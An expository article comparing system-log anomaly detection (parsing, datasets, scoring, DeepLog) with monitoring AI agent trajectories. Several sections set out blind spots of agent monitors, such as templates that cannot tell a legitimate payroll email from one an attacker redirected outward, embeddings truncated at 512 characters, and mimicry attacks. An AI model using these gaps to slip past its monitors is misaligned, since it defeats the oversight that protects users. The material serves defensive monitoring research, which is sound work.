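# Lessons from system log anomaly detection for monitoring autonomous agent trajectories

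## System logs, agent trajectories and how detectors are scored

A system log is a record that a program writes about its own operation as it runs. Programmers put logging statements in the source code, and each time one runs, it adds a line with the time, a short description of the event and usually a severity level such as INFO or FATAL. Log anomaly detection means automatically searching these records for signs of abnormal behaviour. Researchers have worked on it since the 2000s, and many reported near-perfect scores that later proved inflated.

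AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, leave a similar record. The record of one agent's run, called a trajectory, contains the instruction, the agent's reasoning where available, the tool calls and the results, in order. A monitor is a program or model that reads trajectories and flags unsafe ones. Monitors share much of their design with detectors, their counterparts for logs.

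Operators automate the search for anomalies partly because of the volume of logs. *Experience Report* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) puts the output of a large system at about 50 gigabytes an hour, or 120 to 200 million lines. A keyword search for "fail" or "exception" narrows this down, but it produces many false alarms because engineers build large systems to tolerate faults. Such a system may run the same task twice and kill one copy to save time, which leaves worrying messages in the log even though nothing failed.

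Keyword search also misses some failures. *Detecting Large-Scale System Problems by Mining Console Logs* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that fails to write a file and reports no error, perhaps because its developers did not handle that case. The only sign of the failure is that the usual "closing file" message is missing. To notice this, an operator has to collect all the messages about that file and know what a complete set looks like. Keyword search is still common in practice, according to *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of log analysis with language models.

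### The four stages of the pipeline

Most detectors follow a workflow that Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, divide into parsing, grouping, representation and detection.

Log parsing splits each raw message into a log template, which is the constant part of the message, and a list of parameter values. For example, a parser reduces a line about a particular file block to the template "Received block * of size * from *", where asterisks replace the block number, size and address. This works because a fairly small set of logging statements generates the whole log. Detectors usually work on parsed logs, but some recent ones read raw or lightly cleaned text.

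Grouping divides the stream of events into units that the detector evaluates. Messages that share an identifier form a session. If messages have no identifier, the analyst divides the log into windows by number of lines or by time span. Fixed windows do not overlap, while sliding windows do. For example, if hourly windows advance five minutes at a time, each line falls into twelve of them. A short window can split one anomaly across several units, and a long one can mix several anomalies together.

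Representation turns each session or window into numbers. The simplest form is the count vector, a list of how often each event type occurs. In an example from He, Zhu and colleagues, the vector [0, 0, 2, 3, 0, 1, 0] describes a group in which event 3 occurred twice, event 4 three times and event 6 once. A count vector discards order, so writing a block and then deleting it produces the same vector as deleting it and then writing it. Sequential vectors keep the order by listing each event's index number in turn. Semantic vectors use a language model to encode the words of each event's template, which places similarly worded events close together.

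In the last stage, detection, a model takes the numbers and returns a score or a label for each unit. Some models classify units directly as normal or abnormal, while others learn to predict the next event and raise an alarm when the prediction is wrong. No model can recover information that an earlier stage discarded, so if the parser merged two kinds of message into one template, the detector can't tell them apart.

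### A log excerpt beside an agent trajectory

The left column below follows one file block through the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores large files as blocks spread over many machines. The right column follows an agent through a small office task. The values are invented, but the log lines keep the wording of HDFS messages.

| Log of one block | Trajectory of one agent run |
|---|---|
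| (no counterpart) | Run 81, instruction: check this month's invoices and mail a summary to accounts |
| 20:46:40 INFO Receiving block blk_35 src: 10.0.0.4 dest: 10.0.0.7 | Run 81, step 1: `read_file(path="invoices.csv")`; result: 212 rows |
| 20:46:55 INFO Received block blk_35 of size 67108864 from 10.0.0.4 | Run 81, step 2: `run_shell(command="sort invoices.csv")`; result: sorted rows |
| 20:51:12 INFO Verification succeeded for blk_35 | Run 81, step 3: `send_email(to="accounts", body="...")`; result: sent |

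The closest match is between the block identifier and the run identifier. Both group scattered records into one session, which the detector can judge as a unit. But a block goes through a short sequence of steps set by the file system's code (allocation, writing, replication and deletion), while the steps in a run depend on the user's request.

Log messages correspond more loosely to trajectory steps. A step is one tool call with its arguments and result, which a log might record in two or more lines. The result can also be a whole web page or document, far longer than an ordinary log message.

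Of the parallels between system logs and agent trajectories, the one between templates and tool names is the loosest. Both are the fixed part of a record whose other values vary, and count vectors are equally easy to build from either. But a template such as "Verification succeeded for *" describes a single kind of event, while `run_shell` covers both sorting a file and erasing a disk. Much of the meaning of an agent's action is in the arguments, which correspond to the parameter values that many log detectors discard. The instruction given to the agent has no counterpart in the log, and without it a monitor cannot judge whether sending an email was part of the task.

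### Four public datasets

Companies rarely release their logs, so most research relies on a few public collections. *Loghub* (He, He and Zhu, 2020) contains 17 log datasets, only five of which are labeled. Of the four datasets below, HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird are among those five, and Spirit comes from the same group of supercomputer logs as BGL and Thunderbird.

| Dataset | Origin | Size | Unit of labelling | Share of anomalies |
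|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 203-node file system running benchmark workloads | 11,175,629 messages in 575,061 sessions | Session (one block) | 2.93% of sessions |
| BGL | Blue Gene/L supercomputer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 4,747,963 messages | Message | 7.34% of messages |
| Spirit | Supercomputer, Sandia National Laboratories | 272,298,969 messages | Message | 63.47% of messages |
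| Thunderbird | Supercomputer, Sandia National Laboratories | 211,212,192 messages | Message | Varies with the excerpt |

The HDFS log covers less than 39 hours. Its creators used handcrafted rules to label each block as normal or abnormal, and they labelled 16,838 blocks abnormal. The sessions are short, averaging 19.4 messages.

The supercomputer logs date from 2004 to 2006 and cover months of operation. Their labels mark alerts, which *Alert Detection in System Logs* (Oliner, Aiken and Stearley, 2008) defines as messages that merit a system administrator's attention. Experts tagged the lines using both rules and manual work. One failure can produce many alerts, so USENIX's *The LANL data*, a catalogue of failure records, recommends these logs more for work on alerts than for modelling failures.

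Alerts also do not coincide with high severity levels. A copy of BGL on the data-sharing site Hugging Face includes a FATAL message about a missing directory that is labelled normal, and another about a memory-address error that is labelled anomalous. The tags can also be wrong. While checking their own detector's apparent false alarms, Oliner and colleagues discovered ten more categories of alert, with more than 7.5 million messages that the original tagging had missed.

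Spirit and Thunderbird are so large that researchers usually work with an excerpt, and the share of anomalies depends on which excerpt they use. *LogGPT* (2023) gives the 63.47% for Spirit, which covers the full log. In the first five million lines, which Le and Zhang used, the share is 15.29%. For Thunderbird, *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) gives 4.5% for the first five million lines. Le and Zhang's excerpt of ten million lines contains 4,934 alerts, or 0.05%, although their paper prints 0.49%. Two papers can therefore both report a score on Thunderbird when anomalies are about 90 times as common in one excerpt as in the other.

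The unit of counting matters as much. Oliner and colleagues divided the supercomputer logs into node-hours, each containing all the lines that one machine wrote within one hour. Some faults produce bursts of alerts, so most lines in Spirit's full log are alerts even though only 0.207% of its node-hours contain one. Scoring methods that gave credit for bursts made many naive algorithms look close to optimal, so Oliner and colleagues counted each node-hour once, however many alerts it contained.

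Scoring also depends on whether labels apply to whole sessions or single messages. Scoring HDFS line by line would count every ordinary line in an abnormal block as an anomaly, so *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) combines the lines of each session into a single prediction. BGL labels individual messages, and Le and Zhang treat a window of messages as abnormal if it contains at least one alert. Agent benchmarks can likewise label a whole run, as HDFS labels a session, or each tool call, as BGL labels each message.

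### Training with and without anomalies

A supervised detector learns from labeled examples of normal and anomalous behavior. It can learn what separates the two, but someone must first collect and label enough anomalies, which are scarce in many systems.

The alternative is to train the detector on normal data only, so that it models ordinary behaviour and flags whatever departs from it. Papers on logs usually call this semi-supervised training. Ali, Boufaied and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection*, see clear practical advantages in it because it needs no examples of past anomalies. It still depends partly on labels, since somebody has to make sure that the training data are normal. Unsupervised methods are also available, and these use no labels and look for units that lie far from the rest.

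The choice is much the same for agents. A supervised monitor needs unsafe trajectories to train on, while a monitor trained on normal data needs only harmless ones. But the second kind learns what is usual, so using it to detect unsafe behavior means assuming that unusual and unsafe trajectories are linked.

### Measures of detection

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 sessions, 30 of them anomalous. The share of anomalies, or base rate, is 3%, close to that of HDFS. A detector flags 40 sessions, of which 24 are anomalous. The table that sorts these outcomes is called a confusion matrix.

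| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 24 true positives (TP) | 6 false negatives (FN) | 30 |
| Normal | 16 false positives (FP) | 954 true negatives (TN) | 970 |

Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged sessions that are anomalous, here 24/40 = 0.60. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of anomalous sessions that the detector flags, here 24/30 = 0.80. Specificity, TN / (TN + FP), is the share of normal sessions that it does not flag, here 954/970 = 0.98. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, here just under 2%. Because normal sessions far outnumber anomalous ones (970 to 30), even this low rate makes 16 of the 40 alarms false.

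F1, also called the F-measure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score for this detector is 48/70, or 0.69. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect recall cannot make up for very poor precision. F1 leaves out true negatives, the normal sessions that the detector correctly does not flag. Specificity includes them.

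Each of these figures is calculated at a single threshold. Most detectors give every session a score, and somebody sets the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms. Two further measures are calculated from the ranking as a whole. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) says that an operator needs a short list of sessions or windows to inspect, and these two measures suit that need.

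AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous session scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking gets 0.5 whatever the base rate.

Average precision is calculated by going down the ranking from the top and averaging the precision at each point where recall rises, weighted by the size of the rise. A random ranking scores roughly the base rate, so an average precision of 0.30 is poor when a quarter of the cases are anomalous but respectable when 1% are.

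AUROC and average precision can both be calculated for the example if the detector gives only two scores, one for flagged sessions and one for the rest. AUROC is then the mean of recall and specificity, 0.89. For average precision, the flagged sessions raise recall from 0 to 0.80 at a precision of 0.60, which contributes 0.48. Including the remaining sessions raises recall to 1 at a precision of 0.03, which adds 0.006, for a total of 0.49. The same 40 alarms therefore give a specificity of 0.98, an AUROC of 0.89, an F1 of 0.69 and an average precision of 0.49.

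### The F1 of a detector that flags everything

A detector that flags every case needs no training and has no use, but its F1 can be high. Let *p* be the share of anomalous cases among *N*. The detector catches all *pN* anomalies and misses none, so its recall is 1. It also flags the (1 − *p*)*N* normal cases, so its precision is *p*. Putting both into the formula gives

F1 = 2 × *p* × 1 / (*p* + 1) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

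A detector that flags every case has an F1 score of 0.06 on HDFS, where 2.93% of cases are positive, and any working detector will beat that easily. When 72% of cases are positive, its F1 is 1.44/1.72, or 0.84, which a reader who saw no other figure might mistake for a good result. Its average precision would also look respectable, at 0.72. Its specificity of 0 would show that it flags every negative case, and its AUROC of 0.5 would show that it ranks cases no better than chance.

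This formula uses the base rate of the units being tested, which depends partly on how the researcher groups the data. Le and Zhang grouped the BGL log in several ways, as did Xiao and colleagues, and the formula gives a different floor for each grouping.

| Unit in BGL | Share anomalous | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 7.3% | 0.14 |
| Window of 100 messages | 10.1% | 0.18 |
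| Window of one hour | 18.4% | 0.31 |
| Session of one machine | 45.3% | 0.62 |

Every row uses the same log and the same alerts. An F1 of 0.60 would be far above the floor for single messages but slightly below it for machine sessions, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without the share of positive cases in the test set.

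## Turning raw records into events: log parsing and tool calls

Log parsing is easy when the source code is available, because the logging statements contain the templates. But operators often run software whose code they cannot see, so the parser must infer the templates from the messages alone. Engineers used to handwrite regular expressions (search patterns for text) to do this. These are hard to maintain in modern systems, which can gain hundreds of new logging statements a month (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2017, *Drain*).

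### How Drain parses three messages

Drain, the parser that He and colleagues introduced, reads messages one at a time as they arrive and sorts them into groups, each with its own template. It is still in wide use, and Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CelerLog*, name IBM among the companies that have adopted it. Take three messages, the first two in the wording of HDFS and the third invented:

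1. `Received block blk_3587 of size 67108864 from 10.251.42.84`
2. `Received block blk_4003 of size 3542967 from 10.251.42.90`
3. `Received checksum error for packet 12 from 10.251.42.84`

Drain first masks the variables that are easy to recognise, using a few simple regular expressions that the user supplies. For HDFS, these cover block numbers and IP addresses. Drain replaces each match with an asterisk, so message 1 becomes "Received block * of size 67108864 from *". The size remains for now because no expression covers it.

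Drain then looks for the message's place in a tree. The first layer sorts messages by length, because messages from the same logging statement usually have the same number of words. Message 1 has eight words. The next layer sorts by the first word, here "Received", because the opening of a message is more likely to be constant than the rest. A deeper tree would check more leading words. A first word that contains a digit, as in "120 bytes received", goes to a catch-all branch, since otherwise every number would create a new branch. The tree is still empty, so Drain adds the missing branches and creates a group whose template is the masked message, including the size.

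Message 2 also has eight words and starts with "Received", so it follows the same path and arrives at that group. Drain compares the message with the template word by word and calculates the share of positions that match:

similarity = matching positions / number of words = 7/8 = 0.875

Only the sizes differ. For HDFS, He and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5, so message 2 joins the group. Drain puts an asterisk wherever the two differ, and the template becomes "Received block * of size * from *".

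Message 3 follows the same path but matches the template in only three of eight positions ("Received", "from" and the masked address). This similarity of 0.375 is below the threshold, so Drain opens a second group with the template "Received checksum error for packet 12 from *". The 12 stays in the template until a similar message arrives with another number.

A different threshold would have given different events. At 0.3, the value used for BGL, message 3 would have joined the first group and turned its template into "Received * * * * * from *", which covers two unrelated events. At 0.9, message 2 would have been too different to join, and almost every block size would have got its own template. *Plug it and Play on Logs* (2025), which uses a similar tree, describes the extreme case of a threshold of zero, where all messages with the same length and the same leading constants end up in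 one group. The length rule can also produce several templates for one logging statement, because a file name containing spaces changes the word count.

Drain is fast because its tree lets it compare each message with only the few groups at the end of the message's path. In the original tests, Drain parsed more than four million BGL messages in about two minutes.

### Measuring a parser's accuracy

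Researchers score a parser by comparing its output with a set of correct templates. Grouping accuracy (GA) is the share of messages that the parser puts in a group containing every message of that event and no others, so a single stray message makes the whole group wrong. Parsing accuracy (PA) is the share of messages whose template matches the correct one word for word.

Both measures count messages, so frequent events dominate them. Two others count templates instead. *VarParser* (2026) defines the F1 score of grouping accuracy (FGA) from the number of correct groups *N*c, the number of groups that the parser produced *N*p, and the true number *N*g. Precision is *N*c/*N*p and recall is *N*c/*N*g, which gives

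FGA = 2*N*c / (*N*p + *N*g)

The F1 score of template accuracy (FTA) uses the same formula, but a template counts as correct only if both its group and its wording are right.

Suppose a log contains 90 heartbeat messages, 8 file transfers and 2 disk errors. A parser handles the heartbeats perfectly but merges the other two events under one vague template. GA and PA are both 0.90. The parser produced two groups where there should be three, and only one of them is right, so FGA and FTA are 2/(2 + 3) = 0.40. Suppose the heartbeat template also keeps a host name that should be a placeholder. The groups are the same, so GA and FGA don't change, but neither template is now correct, so PA and FTA drop to zero.

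The mistake in this example affects the disk errors, which an operator would most want to see. Ma and colleagues note that rare templates can be crucial for diagnosis and that papers on recent parsers increasingly report FGA and FTA for this reason. The most important measure also depends on the detector, because a count vector needs only correct groups, while a semantic vector also uses the wording.

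### Why an accurate parser need not give an accurate detector

He et al. found early on that parsing accuracy is a poor predictor of how well anomaly detection works. They parsed the HDFS log with four parsers and gave each result to the same detector, which uses principal component analysis to find count vectors that depart from the usual patterns. The detector raised 1,907 false alarms with SHISO, a parser that scored 0.93 on their accuracy measure, but only 275 with Spell, which scored 0.87. Perfect parsing produced 278. The detector also found slightly more real anomalies with SHISO (11,143) than with Spell (10,674).

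Khan, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection*, tested the relationship on a larger scale. They used HDFS and a log from Hadoop, a system for processing data on many machines, because both have anomaly labels and public source code from which to extract the correct templates. They ran 13 parsers, one of them several times because its output varies, which gave 16 parsing results per dataset. On each result they tested five neural networks and two older methods, a support vector machine and a random forest, for a total of 224 combinations of dataset, parsing result and detector. They trained the detectors on the first 80% of sessions, scored them on the rest, and averaged F1 over five repeats.

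Khan and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each parsing measure (GA, PA and FTA) and F1. They counted a correlation as strong if its absolute value was at least 0.7, and found none. On HDFS, the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.66. Seven of the 21 were above 0.4, so for some detectors more accurate parsing was moderately correlated with better detection.

The Hadoop results are much weaker evidence. The test set had only 11 sessions, 10 of them abnormal, and four of the detectors flagged all 11 whichever parser they used. Because nearly every session was abnormal, flagging them all gives an F1 of about 0.95. A third log, from the cloud software OpenStack, had only four abnormal sessions, and Khan and colleagues dropped it after no detector found any of them. The finding therefore rests mainly on the HDFS log, which they had cut to about 300,000 messages to keep running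 times manageable.

Parsing accuracy correlates only weakly with detection performance because accuracy measures weight all messages or templates equally, whereas a detector depends on those that differ between normal and abnormal sessions. For example, two HDFS parsing results had almost the same grouping accuracy (GA), 0.37 and 0.40, but DeepLog, a neural network that learns the normal order of events, reached an F1 of 0.73 with one and 0.10 with the other because the two parsers had parsed different messages correctly.

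On Hadoop, by contrast, parsing results with a GA of 0.12 and 0.77 led to the same F1. One normal session began with events 1, 2, 3, 4 and one abnormal session with 5, 5, 5, 6. The parser LogMine turned these into 1, 2, 3, 3 and 7, 8, 9, 10. Both parsed sequences are wrong, but a detector can still tell them apart.

The property that survives in this example is called distinguishability. Let τ be a parser that turns each session into a sequence of templates, and let *L*n and *L*a be the normal and abnormal sessions. The parser distinguishes them if no normal session and abnormal session end up with the same sequence:

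τ(*L*n) ∩ τ(*L*a) = ∅

To test the effect of distinguishability, Khan and colleagues made a second version of each parsing result. If the original was distinguishable, they merged its most frequent templates until at least one normal session became identical to an abnormal one. If it was not, they removed the few sessions that had such a match. Every detector had a lower average F1 on HDFS without distinguishability: 0.51 against 0.68 for DeepLog, 0.62 against 0.89 for the random forest, and 0.83 against 0.88 for the support vector machine. Merging the most frequent templates also removes other information, which may explain some of the drop.

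Detectors need repeated patterns to learn from as well as distinguishability. A parser that gave every message its own template would make all sessions distinguishable but leave no such patterns. LogCluster came close to this on HDFS, producing 39,998 templates where the source code has 26, and most detectors did badly with its output.

The choice of parser still matters. Khan and colleagues cite Le and Zhang's finding that DeepLog's F1 on Spirit fell from 0.755 to 0.609 when Drain replaced IPLoM as the parser, and Xiao and colleagues found that parser choice affects scores on BGL as well. But finding out which parser suits a detector requires running the detector on each parser's output.

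### Parsers based on language models

Drain compares words without using their meaning. A language model can identify "/etc/hosts" as a path, and therefore probably a variable, even from a single message. Some parsers fine-tune a model on labelled messages, while others prompt it with examples or with a batch of similar messages. Calling a model for every line would be too slow, so many parsers store the templates they have found and reuse them. Ma and colleagues warn that a parser that stores a wrong template can misparse many later messages.

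Measured parsing accuracy depends on the benchmark. *DeepParse* (2026), in which a language model writes the masking expressions, uses a corrected version of LogHub-2k because the original templates contained errors. LogHub-2k has 2,000 messages from each of 16 systems. A sample this small can misrepresent a log of millions of lines, and the accuracy figures Khan and colleagues obtained on larger logs were inconsistent with earlier ones from such samples.

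Shan and colleagues used 14 much larger logs, ranging from 21,320 to 16.6 million messages. They compared Drain with three parsers based on language models and with their own hybrid, CelerLog, using GPT-5.2 wherever a parser needed a model. The table gives averages over the 14 logs.

| Parser | GA | PA | FGA | FTA | Seconds per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 0.843 | 0.481 | 0.554 | 0.278 | 90 |
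| LILAC (without labelled examples) | 0.789 | 0.639 | 0.800 | 0.643 | 772 |
| LogBatcher | 0.914 | 0.786 | 0.909 | 0.722 | 477 |
| LUNAR | 0.888 | 0.830 | 0.816 | 0.703 | 1,126 |
| CelerLog (one processor core) | 0.927 | 0.875 | 0.873 | 0.773 | 110 |

CelerLog first groups similar messages. Where a group contains enough variation, it treats the positions with changing values as variables, which covers 98.7% of messages without a language model. For the rest, the language model returns a list of the words it identifies as variables, and the program checks that they occur in the message. Without the language model, GA falls only from 0.927 to 0.908, but FTA falls from 0.773 to 0.473, so the model helps mainly with rare templates.

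The newer parsers improve much more on wording than on grouping. CelerLog's PA is almost twice Drain's, while its GA is only 0.08 higher. A detector that uses count vectors may gain little from better wording, since it needs only the groups. Some logs are also still hard to parse. CelerLog's PA is 0.451 on Thunderbird, which has 1,241 templates. Shan and colleagues measured parsing and its cost but not detection, and Khan and colleagues tested 13 older parsers that don't use language models, so neither study shows how much these gains help a detector.

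### Messages with no known template

Even with a perfect parser, a detector can encounter events that were absent from its training data. Suppose a file system update changes "Received block * of size * from *" to "Received block * from *, * bytes". The parser correctly creates a new template, but a count vector built from the old log has no entry for it, and a model that predicts the next event was not trained on it. If the detector treats every unknown event as abnormal, it will flag every healthy block whose log includes this message until someone retrains the detector.

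Xiao and colleagues measured how often this happens in BGL. They trained on the first 70% of the log, where their parser found 1,524 templates. Another 1,222 first appeared in the remaining 30%, and 55.5% of the anomalous windows there contained at least one of them. A rule that flagged every new template would therefore catch more than half of those anomalous windows. The number of false alarms would depend on how many normal windows also contain new templates.

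Some of these templates probably don't represent new events. Shan and colleagues list 320 templates in the annotated version of BGL, while the parser that Xiao and colleagues used produced 2,746 in total. This gap suggests that the parser split many events into several templates, so a "new" template may often be a known event with an unfamiliar value left in it.

Detectors commonly avoid flagging everything new in one of two ways. One is to replace all new templates with a single "unknown" symbol. The detector can then still process the session, but a reworded status message looks the same as the first report of a serious fault. The other is to use semantic vectors, which keep a reworded message close to the original. This fails when a message contains no word from the training vocabulary. In BGL, this was true of 418 of the 1,222 new templates, and each received a vector of zeros.

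The same problem arises with agents' tools. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) uses ATBench, a collection of 1,000 agent runs, for testing. ATBench contains 2,084 different tools, although a typical run makes only two or three calls. Many of these tools can therefore appear only a few times, so a monitor that identifies tools only by name would keep encountering new ones.

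### What is the template of a tool call?

A tool call already consists of a tool name and named arguments, so it needs no parser to separate its constant and variable parts. The designer of a monitor still has to decide which arguments belong in the template.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the March payroll to the payroll office. The agent reads `payroll_march.csv` and then makes this call:

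`send_email(to="payroll@firm.example", subject="March payroll", body="...")`

In a second run an attacker has managed to change the address. The instruction, the file, the subject and the body are all the same, but the call is now:

`send_email(to="payroll@other.example", subject="March payroll", body="...")`

The first call does what the user asked, and the second leaks everyone's salary. A monitor can tell them apart only if its template keeps the details that differ between them.

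| What the template keeps | Legitimate call | Leaking call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `send_email` | `send_email` |
| Tool and argument names | `send_email(to=*, subject=*, body=*)` | `send_email(to=*, subject=*, body=*)` |
| Tool name and type of recipient | `send_email(to=internal)` | `send_email(to=external)` |
| Tool name and a hash of the arguments | `send_email`, 4127 | `send_email`, 8803 |

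Both runs produce the same sequence with either of the first two templates, so they are indistinguishable in the sense defined for logs. No detector that uses only these templates can tell them apart, however much data it trains on.

A hash, a number calculated from the full text of the arguments, does separate the leak from the legitimate call. But it also changes when the agent corrects a comma in the body, so harmless emails look as different from one another as those two calls do. The result resembles LogCluster's 39,998 templates, which separate events so finely that few repeat.

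The type of recipient is a more useful level of detail. Error codes are a similar case in log parsing. They look like variables, but Ma and colleagues observe that they sometimes belong in the template because they carry meaning. However, someone has to know in advance which details matter for each tool. For email it may be the domain of the address, for a payment the account and the amount, and for a shell command potentially every word. The monitor also needs the user's instruction, because an external address can be correct, for example if the user asked the agent to write to an outside accountant.

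Zavrak compared two ways of representing calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. The first uses metadata: the tool name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response. The second uses sentence embeddings of the arguments and the response, which represent the meaning of the text as lists of numbers. Attacks on these calls mostly change the content and leave the structure intact, and detectors did much better with embeddings than with metadata (an AUROC above 0.89 against about 0.64).

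Embeddings only partly solve the problem in the email example. Two long emails that differ only in the address probably have very similar embeddings. The system also cuts each text off after 512 characters, so an address that came after a long body would be lost.

### Reducing a run to four letters

Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, compresses runs much further, representing each step by one of four letters. The classifier tries the rule for V first and assigns E to any tool call that fits no other rule.

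| Letter | Meaning | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| V | Verify | Reading something the agent recently wrote, running tests after a change, or retrying a tool straight after an error |
| X | Explore | Reading or searching something new, including the web |
| P | Plan | Reasoning or dividing up the task, as labelled by the agent's own language model |
| E | Execute | Everything else, such as writing files, running commands and changing data through an outside service |

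An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, writes a correction and runs the tests produces X-X-E-V. The letters depend partly on context, since reading a file counts as V if the agent has just written it and as X if the file is new. After choosing the letter, the classifier leaves the file name out of the sequence.

The sequence keeps the order and balance of activities, which is enough to reveal some patterns of success and failure. Deng analysed 347 runs of an agent system called DunCrew, 92.5% of which succeeded. Of the 42 runs that went from planning to exploring and back to planning (P-X-P), only 83.3% succeeded. Deng also encoded 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software. In successful runs, a verification step followed 54.2% of edits, compared with 28.1% in unsuccessful ones. The longest stretch of exploration averaged 4.8 steps in successful runs and 11.0 in unsuccessful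 ones.

A small alphabet also makes patterns easier to count. Four letters allow 64 different sequences of three steps, while 20 tool names allow 8,000, most of which would never occur in a few hundred runs. Every new tool receives one of the existing letters, so there are no unseen templates. However, a new and dangerous tool may be labelled E, just like existing tools.

These results concern whether the agent finished its task, not whether it acted safely. Even at detecting failed tasks, a trial anomaly detector based on features of the letter sequences reached an F1 of only 0.17. Flagging every run would score 0.14, since 26 of the 347 runs failed. Deng attributes the low score to the small number of failures and expects a reliable detector to need more than 1,000 runs.

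More runs would not help distinguish the two payroll emails. Reading the file is recorded as X and sending the email as E, so the legitimate run and the leak both become X-E.

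## How sequence detectors decide that a record is abnormal

Once a log or a trajectory is a sequence of events, the detector needs a rule for deciding which sequences are abnormal. One of the earliest and most influential rules came from computer security. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) applied it to system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. Programs do damage through these calls. Because the calls sit at fixed places in the code, the researchers expected short stretches of them to look much the same across normal runs.

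### Short sequences of system calls

The method builds a table of which calls follow which in normal runs. Take the following run, in which `mmap` maps a file into memory and `getrlimit` looks up a resource limit:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

For each call, the table lists every call that came one, two or three places later.

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
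|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | (none) |

If a new run has `open` instead of `mmap` in fourth place, four of its pairs are missing from the table: `open` followed by `open` three places later, `read` followed by `open` two places later, `open` followed directly by `open`, and `open` followed by `getrlimit` two places later. A run of *L* calls with a look-ahead of *k* places contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs. Here *L* = 8 and *k* = 3, which gives 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

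Forrest and colleagues built such a table for sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages designed to cover as many normal variations as possible, including bounced and forwarded mail. These messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different table entries with a window of six calls. Almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls, so sendmail's normal behaviour was limited enough to learn.

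They then compared other runs with the sendmail table, again using a window of six.

| Run | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Other programs, such as `ls` and `ftp` | 4.8% to 32.1% |
| Attack that appends text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack through the system's error log (four runs) | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Forwarding loop between two accounts | 1.8% |

The forwarding loop is a configuration error, yet its mismatch rate is six times that of the alias attack. Forrest and colleagues reported these rates without choosing a threshold, but any threshold low enough to catch the alias attack would also flag the loop.

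The table omits each call's arguments, so it cannot distinguish two runs that make the same calls on different files. Forrest and colleagues also expected the method to miss an intruder who uses someone else's account, because the programs would still behave normally. Later critics pointed to the method's false alarms and to mimicry attacks, in which an attacker arranges malicious calls to resemble a normal sequence.

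### How DeepLog predicts the next event

A table of this kind treats a pair that occurred once in training the same as one that occurred a million times. DeepLog estimates how likely each possible next event is. Du, Li and colleagues (2017), in *DeepLog*, used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory of earlier items forward. The method works as follows:

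1. A parser converts each log message into the number of its template.
2. In training, the network reads windows of *h* consecutive events from normal sessions and learns to predict the event that follows each window. With *h* = 3, the session 22, 5, 11, 9, 11, 26 provides three examples: 22, 5, 11 → 9; then 5, 11, 9 → 11; then 11, 9, 11 → 26.
3. In use, the network reads the last *h* events and assigns a probability to every known template.
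4. DeepLog ranks the templates by probability. If the event that actually comes next is among the top *g*, DeepLog accepts it, and otherwise flags it.
5. A session counts as abnormal if DeepLog flags at least one of its events.

A detector needs to accept more than just the most likely next event because programs branch. For example, after a system tries to connect to another machine, it may normally log either that it is waiting or that it has connected.

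Suppose a program has just opened a file, and DeepLog's network gives these probabilities for the next event: read 0.60, write 0.35, close 0.04 and delete 0.01. If these probabilities are accurate for normal runs, the total probability of the events DeepLog flags is the share of normal events it will wrongly flag at this point.

| *g* | Events accepted | Normal events flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | 40% |
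| 2 | read, write | 5% |
| 3 | read, write, close | 1% |
| 4 | read, write, close, delete | 0% |

If a fault makes the program close the file without reading or writing anything, DeepLog flags this when *g* is 1 or 2 but misses it when *g* is 3. If the fault deletes the file instead, DeepLog catches it when *g* is 3 or less. When *g* is 4, DeepLog accepts every known event, so it can't detect either fault. Raising *g* therefore removes some false alarms but hides more kinds of anomaly.

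False alarms also accumulate over a session, since one flagged event is enough to flag the whole session. On HDFS, the network's top two predictions included the actual next event 96.1% of the time in normal data, and its top five included it 99.8% of the time. A session averages 19.4 messages. If errors were independent, *g* = 2 would flag 1 − 0.961^19.4, or 54%, of normal sessions, and *g* = 5 would flag about 4%. This helps explain why Du and colleagues set *g* to 9, with *h* = 10. Their version of HDFS has 29 templates, so DeepLog accepts almost a third of them at every step.

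The rule also uses only the ranking of the probabilities, not their size. If one event has a probability of 0.997 and three others have 0.001 each, *g* = 2 accepts an event that should occur once in a thousand times. In the file example, the same setting rejects an event that should occur four times in a hundred. A cut-off on the probability itself would avoid this inconsistency, but would depend on the network estimating small probabilities accurately.

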